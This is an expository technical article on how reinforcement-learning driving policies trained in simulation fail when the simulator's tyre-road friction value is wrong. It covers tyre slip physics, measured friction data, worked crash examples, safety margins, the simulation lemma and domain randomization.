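# Reinforcement learning with unknown road friction: how driving policies fail when the model is wrong, and what makes them robust

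## Tyre grip and policies trained in simulation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In driving, the result is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the vehicle senses into commands for steering, throttle and brake. Engineers usually train such policies in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and then transfer them to a real vehicle. The simulator needs a value for the grip between tyre and road, which limits how hard a vehicle can brake and how fast it can take a bend. Grip is more than ten times higher on good asphalt than on smooth ice, and ordinary cars have no sensor that measures it directly. If the simulator's value is wrong for the road, the policy learns the wrong braking points and cornering speeds.

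### Slip and the friction coefficient

A car steers and brakes by pushing on the road through four hand-sized patches of rubber. The friction coefficient, μ, is the largest horizontal force a tyre can exert on the surface, divided by the load pressing it down. A tyre carrying a load of 4,000 newtons can push with up to 3,600 newtons where μ is 0.9 and up to 400 where μ is 0.1. In *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, Müller and Müller instead use μ for the ratio of the forces at any moment and call its maximum the friction potential. Here μ means the maximum, and μ(κ) means the force ratio at a given slip κ.

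Different instruments give different friction coefficients (μ) on the same surface. For this reason, the National Academies' *Primer on Friction*, written for people who operate road-testing equipment, rejects the use of a constant μ for each pair of materials when one of them is an air-filled tyre. The constant-μ model, still taught in school physics, dates back to Guillaume Amontons in 1699. Rubber deforms, and a rolling tyre produces force only if it slips a little.

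Lengthwise slip is the gap between the speed of the tread and the speed of the car. For a wheel of radius r that turns at a rate ω while the car moves at speed v, Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, gives the slip ratio as

κ = (rω − v) / v

A freely rolling wheel has κ = 0 and a locked one κ = −1, though work on braking often drops the minus sign. Sideways slip is measured by the slip angle α, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. In a corner these directions differ slightly and the tread bends sideways, which produces the cornering force.

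Force rises steeply with slip, peaks and then falls. One common description is the Burckhardt curve, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *muSync-GS*, use to give synthetic driving videos realistic braking:

μ(κ) = c₁(1 − e^(−c₂κ)) − c₃κ

The exponential term produces the curve's rise, and the last term produces its decline. With the constants for dry asphalt, the curve peaks at 1.17, at about 17% slip, and falls to 0.76 when the wheel locks. The wet-asphalt curve peaks at 0.80, at 13% slip, and falls to 0.51. The snow curve peaks at 0.19, at 6% slip, and falls to 0.13. Chen and colleagues then rescale the curve's height to match the surface. Friction is about a third lower on the wet-asphalt curve than on the dry one. *Sealing is at the Origin of Rubber Slipping on Wet Roads* calculates a similar drop, about 30%, from the measured roughness of one asphalt surface, where water sealed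 into the hollows of the road makes it smoother for the rubber.

Braking becomes unstable once slip passes the peak of the force curve. A braked wheel obeys J·dω/dt = rFx − T, where J is its inertia, r its radius, Fx the force of the road on the tyre and T the brake torque. Below the peak, harder braking increases slip, which increases the road force until the two torques balance again. Above it, more slip reduces the force, so the imbalance grows and the wheel locks. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) avoid this by adding torque below the peak slip and releasing it above, the rule given in *Rubber friction and tire dynamics* (2010). A controller cannot assume it knows the peak slip, which is about 6% for the tyre modelled in that paper and 17% in the dry Burckhardt curve. For the modelled tyre, the height of the peak also falls as speed rises.

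At the peak the tyre is saturated: it already exerts all the force the surface allows, and more steering or braking adds none. Braking and cornering also share one budget. With Fx the lengthwise force, Fy the sideways force and Fz the load,

Fx² + Fy² ≤ (μFz)²

On a plot of longitudinal force Fx against lateral force Fy, the forces available to a tyre fill a disc, whose edge engineers call the friction circle. A car that rounds a bend at 90% of the highest speed its grip allows uses 81% of its maximum tyre force for cornering, because cornering force grows with the square of speed. That leaves √(1 − 0.81²), or 59%, of the maximum force for braking.

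Field data may show the effect of the friction circle. In *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values* (2024), Hjort, Bruzelius and colleagues towed a trailer that measures friction with a braked test wheel. Its readings fell by 10% when the driver followed a slalom with a sideways acceleration of 0.1 g. The circle predicts that loss on a surface with μ near 0.23, although Hjort and colleagues do not make the connection.

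### Stopping distance, cornering speed and measured friction

Suppose every tyre brakes at its peak on a level road. The total force is μmg, and over a distance d it has to absorb the car's kinetic energy, so μmgd = ½mv² and

d = v² / (2μg)

In a bend of radius R the car needs a sideways force of mv²/R and the tyres can supply at most μmg. The highest speed is therefore

v = √(μgR)

Mass cancels in both. Stopping distance varies as 1/μ, so the same error in μ changes the distance far more on slippery ground. From 100 km/h, a car needs about 5 metres more than the driver expected if μ is 0.8 instead of 0.9, but 197 metres more if it is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

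The best source here for real friction values on bare roads is Müller and Müller, who evaluated 2,080 emergency stops at 32 points on public roads in and around Berlin. The drivers braked hard enough to activate the ABS, and μ is the deceleration divided by g. For winter surfaces, Hjort and colleagues report trailer measurements from prepared test tracks in northern Sweden. The last two columns below are calculated from the formulas.

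| Surface | Measured friction | Stopping distance from 100 km/h | Highest speed in a bend of 100 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.66–1.05 | 60–37 m | 92–116 km/h |
| Dry, moist and wet roads together | 0.5–1.05 | 79–37 m | 80–116 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.28–0.44 | 140–89 m | 60–75 km/h |
| Prepared ice | 0.05–0.45 | 787–87 m | 25–76 km/h |

The winter rows come from a trailer that uses a standard test tyre at a nominal 20% slip, so they do not give the peak grip of any particular car. The snow on such test tracks is also much harder than on most roads. In brake tests with more than 40 tyres on hard-packed snow, ABS stops achieved about 85% of peak grip, which makes the stopping distance 18% longer than it would be at the peak.

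The friction ranges of ice and snow also overlap, so "icy" or "snowy" is a poor substitute for a value of μ. Friction depends on the tyre as well. In *Not roadworthy* (2023), a test by the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute (VTI), the worst all-weather tyre needed 50% more distance to stop on ice than the reference tyre, which by the formula means its μ was a third lower. Road-testing instruments are a poor guide to braking for similar reasons. Müller and Müller found a correlation of 0.07 between their braking results on dry roads and readings from a standard pendulum tester, which swings a rubber block across the surface.

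Road authorities set low friction requirements for winter roads. Zein (2009), in *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using Friction Testing*, lists a Swedish requirement for friction of 0.20 to 0.35, depending on temperature, precipitation and road class. Norway required 0.4 on busy roads within a set time, and used levels of 0.15 and 0.25 on quiet ones. Zein warns that the two countries' figures are not comparable because they measure friction differently.

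Friction also tends to be lowest where vehicles need it most. *Pavement Friction for Road Safety* (2023), a primer from the US Federal Highway Administration, counts a road as safe if friction supply at least equals friction demand, the amount a manoeuvre needs. It repeats a 1967 finding that traffic polishes the stones in the road surface fastest where tyres slip most, which leaves the lowest friction on high-speed roads, curves and approaches to junctions. A simulator that assigns friction values at random along its roads lacks this correlation, so its bends will have more grip than real ones.

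### Learning to drive with a hidden parameter

The standard mathematical frame for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′, a reward for each step, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state and action fix the odds of what comes next, whatever happened before. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

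J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Trajectory Control*, Frauenknecht, Ehlgen and Trimpe (2023) set up such a process for a car that has to follow a planned path in the CARLA driving simulator. The state includes the car's speeds, accelerations, turning rates and steering angle, its last five actions, and its deviation from the path, but not friction. Each action changes the steering and the throttle or brake. The reward subtracts penalties for leaving the path, missing the target speed, pointing the wrong way and cornering roughly.

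The unknown friction, θ, affects the transition probabilities, P_θ(s′|s,a). From the same state, full braking for a tenth of a second slows a car by 0.88 m/s on a road with μ = 0.9, but by only 0.29 m/s on one with μ = 0.3. If the brake command is only 2 m/s², the next state is almost the same on both roads, because both have enough grip for that deceleration. Gentle driving therefore reveals little about θ, which is the central difficulty of friction sensing.

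When the friction parameter θ is hidden, the observed state is no longer Markov, because the car's recent actions and its response to them give information about θ that its present speed and position do not. A policy trained at one simulated value θ_sim maximises the return J under θ_sim, but its return on a real road depends on that road's θ. If the road is more slippery than in the simulator, the best policy in the simulator may brake too late to stop. One attempt to address this problem is domain randomization, which samples new values of θ during training.

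Training on the road would expose a policy to the real θ, but it is impractical mainly because it takes so much driving. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that standard algorithms such as soft actor-critic typically need millions of samples, which they call infeasible on real vehicles and impractical even in detailed simulators. At ten decisions a second, one million samples take about 28 hours of driving, and much of the early driving is bad. Their simulated car is reset when it strays too far from the path, but a real car can't be reset after it goes into a ditch. The more sample-efficient methods they tested, all in simulation, cut the number of interactions by more than a factor of ten, but this does not make exploration at the limit of grip safe.

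A simulator in turn needs a dynamics model: equations that give the next state. A popular cheap choice is the single-track or "bicycle" model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. Ojala uses it to estimate friction rather than to train a policy, but the physics is the same. With vx and vy the forward and sideways speeds, Ω the turning rate, δ the steering angle, and lf and lr the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, the sideways and turning motions are

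m(dvy/dt + Ωvx) = Fyf cos δ + Fxf sin δ + Fyr

I·dΩ/dt = lf(Fyf cos δ + Fxf sin δ) − lr·Fyr

where f and r mark the front and rear tyres, m is the mass and I the car's resistance to turning. μ does not appear. It enters only as a ceiling on the tyre forces.

Because the model merges the left and right wheels, it has no body roll and no transfer of load to the outer wheels in a bend. It also cannot represent a car with its left wheels on ice and its right wheels on asphalt, which swings round when the driver brakes. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) goes further and uses one average friction coefficient for all four tyres. An average of 0.5 can then describe either an evenly damp road or a road with 0.9 on one side and 0.1 on the other.

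Ojala also models the lengthwise shift of load. The simulated sedan has 8,186 newtons on each axle at rest, and braking at 0.8 g moves about 2,200 newtons from the rear axle to the front. The rear tyres therefore lose over a quarter of their load and about the same share of their grip.

### What more data can remove and what it cannot

Uncertainty about friction can be epistemic or aleatoric. It is epistemic when a car is on a uniform road with an unknown μ. Each hard stop then narrows the range of possible values, and enough stops determine μ. The uncertainty is aleatoric when μ varies from place to place, as it does with patches of ice or packed snow. Even if the friction under the wheels is known exactly, it may be different fifty metres ahead. A policy cannot eliminate this uncertainty, so it has to allow for it, for instance by keeping a safety margin.

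How much of each a car faces depends on how fast friction changes along the road. Ojala models μ as a random function of distance, with a mean and a variance at every point and a correlation between points that fades as they move apart. For two points a distance x apart, that correlation is

(1 + √3·x/ℓ)·e^(−√3·x/ℓ)

where ℓ is a length scale that the method fits between 10 and 500 metres. Suppose a car at 100 km/h measures μ under its tyres perfectly, finds 0.9, and so needs 44 metres to stop. If ℓ is 500 metres, the correlation over that distance is 0.99, and the measurement removes 98% of the variance at the stopping point. With an ℓ of 20 metres the correlation is 0.11 and the measurement removes about 1%. The same perfect sensor is nearly sufficient on one road and nearly useless on the other.

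Real winter roads can resemble the bad case. The Aurora program's *Roadway Friction Modeling* (2023), a study for a group of highway agencies, plots a drive near Luleå in Sweden on which a friction wheel measured 0.7 or more most of the way, with a few short stretches well below. The nearby weather stations had recorded no precipitation in the preceding three hours, though one had gaps in its data. Whether a slippery patch counts as chance depends on the data available. It is chance for a car whose sensors can't detect it, but a car that skidded there ten minutes earlier has a record of it, which is why Ojala proposes that vehicles share friction maps.

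Even the uncertainty that more data can remove does not shrink evenly. Road-weather stations in Colorado, also in the Aurora study, reported a friction value of 0.82 so often that the researchers deleted those records before training, because they feared their models would learn to predict high friction. Different sensors agreed well when friction was above 0.7 but diverged when it was below 0.6. Low-friction data are therefore scarce and unreliable, so a policy or model that learns from everyday driving will have the least uncertainty about high-friction roads, where knowing the grip precisely matters least.

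All of this assumes that some value of θ makes the simulator right. If the simulator uses a different value, it has a parameter error. If no value would make it right, the error is in the form of the model, and engineers call it structural. Amontons's constant-μ model has a structural error when applied to tyres. The friction circle has a milder structural error, since real tyres grip somewhat differently lengthwise and sideways; Ojala had to take the sideways limit of the simulated tyre as the "true" μ because no single number covered both. The simulator in *Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters* (2024) computes lengthwise force from lengthwise slip and sideways force from sideways slip, each with a curve built from two cubic pieces, and these equations don't limit the combined force to the friction circle.

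Structural errors differ widely in how much they reduce braking force. Suppose a simulator represents snow by shrinking the dry Burckhardt curve, which leaves the peak at 17% slip when it should be at 6%. A brake controller that targets 17% slip still gets 97% of the available force on the correct snow curve, because that curve is nearly flat past its peak. The same mistake is worse on ice, where Hjort and colleagues found a marked peak at low slip and much less friction beyond it.

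More data does not correct a structural error in a model, and can hide it. Frauenknecht and colleagues guard against errors in learned dynamics by training several neural networks on the same driving data. The networks' predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, which serves as a warning. But networks that share a wrong assumption can all make the same wrong prediction. For example, a program that fits one constant μ to the dry Burckhardt curve would get 1.17 from stops at the peak and 0.76 from stops with locked wheels. Given thousands of both, it would produce an intermediate value that is wrong for both kinds of stop, yet has little estimated uncertainty.

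## How a wrong friction value causes a crash

If a simulator's value of μ is too high, the policy learns to drive too fast for the real road, and the tyres reach their grip limit before the car has stopped or turned. If the value is too low, the policy is slow but usually safe. Overestimating μ is therefore much more dangerous than underestimating it, and a method that does both equally often will still cause crashes.

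### Why training leads to the limit of grip

Suppose a driving policy is rewarded for speed and heavily penalized for hitting an obstacle a distance d ahead. In the simulator, its return rises with speed up to √(2μ̂gd), where μ̂ is the simulator's friction coefficient, and drops sharply above that speed because the car can no longer stop in time. Training therefore raises the policy's speed toward this limit. Noise in the simulated sensors or steering causes some crashes during training, so the policy learns to stay slightly below the limit, by a margin that depends on the simulated noise. Training adds no margin for the error in μ̂, because that error is the same in every episode and never causes a crash in the simulator.

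*Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (Gu, Chitta and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this general kind. The reward at each step is the progress made along a planned path, multiplied by factors that shrink when the car strays from the path, misses the planned speed or moves jerkily. Colliding or leaving the road ends the episode and brings a fixed penalty. Friction is not a term in the reward and affects it only through what the simulated car can do.

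Lap times show how much of the available grip a racing policy uses. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024), a learned policy trained on four vehicle set-ups and then drove 100 others with tyre friction in between. It completed a lap in every one, and its lap times in seconds fitted

118.65 − 25.77λf − 7.00λr

with an average error of 0.02 seconds, where λf and λr scale the friction of the front and rear tyres. With both factors near 1, a lap takes about 86 seconds, and 1% more grip at every wheel saves 0.33 seconds. If grip limited the car's speed everywhere, speed would grow with √μ and the saving would be 0.43 seconds. The policy therefore gets about three quarters of the largest possible benefit, and engine power on the straights probably accounts for most of the rest.

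A policy with a gentler task can be far less sensitive to a wrong friction value. If it never brakes or corners harder than 3 m/s², it is safe on any road with μ above about 0.31, whatever value its simulator used.

### An obstacle 50 metres ahead

Suppose the obstacle is 50 metres away and the simulator's μ was 0.8. The highest speed from which the car could stop in time is

v = √(2 × 0.8 × 9.81 × 50) = 28.0 m/s

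or 101 km/h. If the true μ is 0.3, full braking from this speed takes 133 metres, and the car reaches the obstacle at 22 m/s (80 km/h). Its sensors reveal the problem almost at once, because it slows at 2.9 m/s² instead of 7.8. By then it should already have been braking for 83 metres.

If the error is reversed, the policy assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3 on a road where it is 0.8. It approaches at 17.2 m/s (62 km/h) and could stop within 19 metres. If it keeps to that speed, it loses about 23 seconds per kilometre.

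Braking over a distance d takes 2μgd off the square of the speed, so a car that drives at the limit for μ̂ hits the obstacle at

v_hit = v·√(1 − μ/μ̂)

Because of the square root, even a small overestimate of friction leaves the car with substantial speed at the obstacle. If μ̂ is 5% too high, the car reaches the obstacle at 22% of its initial speed, which is 6.1 m/s in this example. Underestimating friction by 5% only makes the car drive 2.5% slower than it safely could.

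### What happens when the tyres saturate

In a bend, a policy can correct small errors by steering more or less. This works only while the front tyres have force to spare. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, use a standard formula for the sideways force of a tyre, which one can rearrange as

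Fy = Fmax·[1 − (1 − u)³], with u = C·tan α / (3Fmax)

Here α is the slip angle, C is the tyre's cornering stiffness and Fmax is the largest sideways force available, which is μFz if the car is neither braking nor accelerating. The formula holds up to u = 1, beyond which the tyre slides and the force stays at Fmax.

At small slip angles the force is close to C·tan α, whatever the friction, so a car on a slippery road responds to gentle steering just as it did in the simulator. Suppose a policy trained at μ = 0.8 takes a bend with 90% of the available sideways force, which requires u = 0.54. At the same slip angle on a road with μ = 0.3, u is 1.43, so the tyre is saturated and supplies 42% of the force it supplied in training. More steering would still have added force in the simulator, at 22% of the initial rate, but on the real road it adds none, and with tyres whose force falls past the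 peak it reduces the force.

A policy that learned to steer more whenever the car runs wide will therefore keep turning the wheel without effect. Braking would help, but it uses the same limited friction as steering. If the rear tyres saturate first, the car spins instead of running wide. Zhou and colleagues describe the state beyond saturation as unstable drifting, which needs a different tyre model and active control of the car's sideways motion. If a policy always stayed below the limit in training, its training data contain no examples of this state.

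At μ = 0.8, a car can take a bend of 100 m radius at up to 28.0 m/s. If μ is actually 0.3, the tightest curve the tyres allow at that speed has a radius of 267 m. Even with perfect steering, the car is a metre off its intended path after 0.64 seconds.

The decisive mistake is entering the bend too fast. *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about a learned racing policy whose actions pass through a function that keeps them within a friction limit. If friction falls while the policy is in use, the car is most likely to exceed the real limit in sharp corners, where it can keep grip only by slowing down. Engineers can give the function a lower limit, but if the new limit is much lower, the car may not finish a lap. This is probably because the function restricts the tyre forces while the policy still brakes as if the old limit applied.

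*Path-Tracking for Autonomous Vehicles at the Limit of Friction* (Laurense, Goh and Gerdes, 2017) uses data from a real autonomous vehicle to show that a model-based controller needs to know μ to within about 2% to follow a path by steering at the limit. Friction estimators of the time were not that accurate. Since cornering speed grows with √μ, a 2% error in μ corresponds to an error of only 1% in speed, or 0.3 m/s at 28 m/s.

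Laurense and colleagues also found a way to avoid the requirement, inspired by data from a professional racing driver. Their controller holds the front tyres at the slip angle that gives the most force and follows the path by changing speed, slowing down to tighten the car's circle and speeding up to widen it. The vehicle tracked a circular path at the limit without any prior value of μ. The tyre formula above suggests why this method better tolerates error in the slip angle. At u = 0.8, where the slip angle is 20% below the ideal, the tyre still supplies 99% of its maximum force.

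### Four controllers on the same track

Zhou and colleagues compared fixed friction values in simulation. Their controllers use model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with an explicit dynamics model and carries out the first step of the plan. These controllers are not learned policies, but they also plan for the fastest progress that the assumed grip allows.

The track is 2,411 metres long. It starts with 23 metres of dry road at μ = 1.0, followed by stretches at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. The first slippery stretch ends at about 460 metres. Three of the controllers kept one value of μ throughout, while the fourth updated its estimate as it drove.

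| Assumed μ | Result | Largest sideways error | Largest heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, fixed | Crashed at 200 m | At least 6 m | 22.7° |
| 0.6, fixed | Crashed at 262 m | At least 6 m | 21.0° |
| 0.3, fixed | Finished in 202.7 s | 0.78 m | 5.5° |
| 1.0 at first, then adapted | Finished in 153.2 s | 0.77 m | 5.4° |

Both optimistic controllers crashed on the first slippery stretch, and the one with the larger error crashed 62 metres sooner. They kept replanning from the car's actual position, but each used its original, wrong μ in every new plan. The adaptive controller started with the same μ as the one that crashed first, but avoided a crash by sharply lowering its estimate when the car reached the slippery stretch.

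The cautious controller assumed a μ of 0.3, the lowest value on the track. It stayed in its lane but took 32% longer than the adaptive controller, and where the true μ was 0.8, it cornered at no more than about 61% of the possible speed. Because the assumed value was never too high, the experiment does not show how large an overestimate would cause a crash.

### Learned policies on unfamiliar surfaces

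Gu and colleagues tested learned policies in a similar way. They first trained neural networks to imitate the car physics of BeamNG.tech, a detailed driving simulator. They then trained policies on these faster networks and ran the policies in BeamNG.tech without further training. Every policy they tested completed the lap on a dry version of the 2.8 km Putnam Park racing circuit.

They then added seven patches of ice. Over ten runs each, three policies trained only on asphalt lost control after an average of 19%, 30% and 40% of the lap. The policy that reached 30% used a network with built-in tyre physics, the type that had produced the best policies on the dry track. That policy's average heading error grew from 0.01 radians to 0.37, or about 21 degrees. Driving well on the familiar surface therefore did not mean a policy could handle ice. Policies that had also trained on ice got further,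 to 59% and 83% of the lap.

The planned path also contributed to these crashes. It was the fastest lap in a set of recorded race-car laps, and its speeds took no account of the ice. In a second test, Gu and colleagues took 200 turning scenes from real traffic and made the road icy from the third second. The asphalt-trained policies succeeded in 18% and 27.5% of cases, and the best policy with experience of ice succeeded in only 39%. Some of those turns may have been impossible at the planned speed. In a car with a separate planner, a wrong μ can therefore make the planner set too high a speed and make the policy that follows the plan respond wrongly when the tyres slide.

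A smaller error in μ can have little effect. In *SceneFactory*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy at μ = 1.1 and tested it in simulated traffic at 0.86. On both surfaces, it reached its goal in 78% of cases and had a collision rate of 6.3%. The only safety measure that got worse was the deceleration a car would need to avoid hitting its neighbour, v²/(2d), where v is the closing speed and d is the gap. The average of its highest values rose from 50 to 59 m/s². Both figures are several times what any of these tyres could deliver, so they probably reflect moments when the gap was tiny. The stable success rate suggests that the policy seldom needed the lost grip.

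Zhu and colleagues also tested a policy trained on a model in which the wheels never slip sideways, as if cornering grip were unlimited. It succeeded every time in that model but only 47% of the time in a fuller model with suspension and sliding tyres. A policy trained in the fuller model succeeded 80% of the time in it, so about 33 percentage points of the fall come from training on the wrong model and 20 from the harder task.

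### When underestimating grip is dangerous

The reverse transfer in Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that more grip than expected can cause crashes. The policy trained with sliding tyres reached its goal 99.5% of the time in the no-slip model, but its collision rate rose from 4.6% to 48%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the policy oversteering to make up for forces that were absent from the no-slip model.

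Tall vehicles can instead tip over when friction is high. *Control of rough terrain vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports tests of a learned controller for a forestry vehicle at friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.1. Friction made little difference over most of this range, but performance fell above 0.8 because the vehicle often exceeded its roll limit. On flat ground, a vehicle with track width T and a centre of gravity at height h tips over at a sideways acceleration of about gT/(2h). If the friction coefficient μ is greater than T/(2h), the vehicle tips before it slides.

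A friction value that is too low can also lead to a bad choice in an emergency. At 20 m/s and μ = 0.8, a car can stop in 25 metres. If its policy learned at μ = 0.3 that stopping takes 68 metres, it may swerve into another lane to avoid an obstacle 30 metres ahead when it could have stopped in time.

Despite these exceptions, underestimating friction is still generally safer than overestimating it for ordinary cars. Each exception depends on a manoeuvre that higher grip makes riskier or that the policy wrongly rules out, whereas an overestimate is dangerous in any manoeuvre that needs more grip than the road provides.

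### Why a good average is not enough

An engineer might measure friction many times and use the average as the simulator's μ. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the best estimate of a parameter were its true value. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) proves that certainty equivalence fails in a simple braking problem. The proof concerns a fixed rule for choosing speed, not a learned policy.

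A car starts at a distance D from a wall. Its greatest deceleration, θ, is constant but unknown; for a car that brakes at the tyres' peak, θ = μg. The car has already made n safe stops and measured its deceleration in each, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The controller takes the average of these measurements, θ̂, and approaches at v = √(2Dθ̂), the highest safe speed if the average is right. It then needs a distance of

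v²/(2θ) = D·θ̂/θ

to stop, so it hits the wall whenever θ̂ is greater than θ. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative, and so is the error of their average. The probability of a collision is therefore exactly 1/2 for every n. More data bring θ̂ closer to θ, which makes the overshoot shorter but no less frequent.

The remedy is to subtract a margin m from the average. Since θ̂ has a standard deviation of σ/√n, the car overshoots with probability

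P(θ̂ − m > θ) = 1 − Φ(m√n/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. To keep this probability at or below a chosen δ, the margin has to be at least

m = σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n

The table below applies this to the 50-metre example with a true μ of 0.8. It sets σ to 30% of θ, as in Saligrama's numerical illustration. The last two columns are for δ = 1%, and the speed is what the controller chooses if its average happens to be exact. Without a margin, that speed would be 28.0 m/s.

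| Measured stops | Collision probability without margin | Average overshoot when it happens | Margin, as a share of θ | Speed with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 4.0 m | 23% | 24.5 m/s |
| 100 | 50% | 1.2 m | 7% | 27.0 m/s |
| 900 | 50% | 0.4 m | 2% | 27.7 m/s |

A collision in 1% of approaches is still far too many. Reducing the collision probability δ to one in a million raises Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) from 2.33 to 4.75. After 100 stops, the margin is then 14% and the speed is 25.9 m/s, so the car must drive a further 1.1 m/s slower to reduce the risk ten-thousandfold.

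This margin covers a single approach. If the controller updates its average after every stop and never uses a margin, Saligrama gives the probability of at least one collision after n such updates as

1 − (2n choose n)/4ⁿ

which is 82% for n = 10 and 94% for n = 100. It grows more slowly than for independent coin tosses because successive averages share most of their data. To cover a whole series of approaches, Saligrama uses a lower confidence bound that holds at every step at once. For 5,000 approaches with a total collision probability of at most 1 in 25 million, its margin after 100 stops works out at about 19% of θ. In 20,000 simulated series, the controller that used this bound never hit the wall.

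These results assume that θ stays the same and that the measurements have no systematic error. If most measurements come from grippier roads, more data make a collision more likely. Suppose the measurements average 10% too high and σ is again 30% of θ. Without a margin, the probability of a collision is Φ(0.1√n/0.3), which is 84% after 9 stops and 99.96% after 100. Saligrama's braking problem is also favourable because every safe stop provides a new measurement. In other problems, a controller cannot safely collect enough evidence before needing it.

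### A general bound on the damage

Reinforcement learning theory has a general result on the harm a wrong simulator can do, known as the simulation lemma. It measures the simulator's error by ε. To find ε, one adds up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state, and takes the largest such sum over all states and actions. The result is 0 for a perfect simulator and 2 for one whose predictions do not overlap with reality at all. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator gets them right, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma as

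|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

where V is a policy's expected return on the real road, V̂ is its expected return in the simulator and γ is the discount factor. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it with the same constant. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how many steps offer a chance of error, and the other how much future reward each error can cost.

The lemma bounds how much a single policy's value can differ between the simulator and the real road. A policy optimised in the simulator can fall short of the best policy for the real road by up to twice this bound, because the simulator's value for the optimised policy may be too high by the full bound and its value for the best real-road policy too low by the same amount.

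At γ = 0.99 the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is 4,950ε, which exceeds 100 and is uninformative once ε exceeds 0.02. Tiny friction errors are enough to make ε this large. If full braking lasts a tenth of a second and random effects spread the resulting speed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, an error of 0.01 in μ gives ε = 0.16 and a bound of about 770.

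Lobel and Parr show that part of the problem is the lemma's accounting. It adds a fresh error of the same size at every step, so the total soon exceeds all the probability there is. By tracking how much the real and simulated futures still overlap, they obtain

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

which can never exceed the highest possible return. For the error of 0.01 in μ it gives 89 out of 100, which is still of little practical use.

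No general bound based on ε alone can be tighter than Lobel and Parr's, because they construct a case that reaches it exactly. The case has two states, one that earns a reward of 1 at every step and one that earns nothing for ever. In one model the first state lasts indefinitely, and in the other each step has a probability of ε/2 of leading to the second state. The model without this transition is like a simulator that leaves out a crash. At γ = 0.99, a crash probability of 1% per step halves the expected return that such a simulator predicts.

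The bound is loose for friction partly because ε comes from the worst state and action. Full braking sets its value even if the policy hardly ever brakes fully, and gentle driving, where the two models agree, doesn't lower it. The lemma also doesn't account for the direction of the error, since ε is the same whichever model is the real one. Swapping 0.3 and 0.8 in the 50-metre example leaves ε unchanged, but the outcome changes from a few lost seconds to a collision at 80 km/h.

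## Training on many friction values

A policy trained at a single friction value has no margin for error in that value. Domain randomization addresses this by drawing a new friction value for each training episode. A policy that drives at the limit of grip for one value then runs out of grip in episodes where friction is lower.

### The algorithm

An engineer first chooses a probability distribution p(μ). Training then repeats three steps:

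1. Draw a value of μ from p(μ) and set the simulator to it.
2. Run the policy for one episode without giving it μ.
3. Adjust the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

Over many episodes this maximises the average return

J_avg(π) = E[J(π; μ)], with μ drawn from p(μ)

where J(π; μ) is the policy's expected return on a road with friction μ. The finished policy then goes onto the real vehicle without further training, which engineers call zero-shot transfer.

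An early success with a robot arm made the method popular for physical parameters such as friction. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the puck's friction. On the real arm, a policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 trials. The same type of network trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with memory succeeded in 89% of 28. Friction was one of several simulator errors that mattered. When the researchers fixed the puck's friction in training and randomized the rest, the success rate of the policy with memory fell to 48%. It fell to 29% when they instead fixed the time between actions, and to 25% when they left out sensor noise.

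### Choosing the distribution

The range of μ used in training determines which road conditions the policy experiences. *CycleRL* (2026), which trains a self-balancing bicycle, draws tyre friction uniformly between 0.5 and 1.2. That range covers the bare roads Müller and Müller measured around Berlin, but none of the packed snow or ice on the Swedish test tracks. *CTBC* (2025), which trains a two-legged robot with wheels, uses 0.2 to 1.6, partly to compensate for the simulator's simplified contact physics. A wide range can therefore also crudely compensate for structural error.

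The shape of the friction distribution matters as much as its endpoints. If μ is sampled uniformly between 0.1 and 1.0, 22% of episodes have a value below 0.3, compared with 48% if its logarithm is sampled uniformly over the same range. Peng and colleagues sampled the logarithm uniformly, which gives equal weight to equal ratios of μ. This suits braking because stopping distance is proportional to 1/μ. Software can also affect the shape unintentionally. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) replaced a standard routine that would have given half of all samples equal static and sliding friction.

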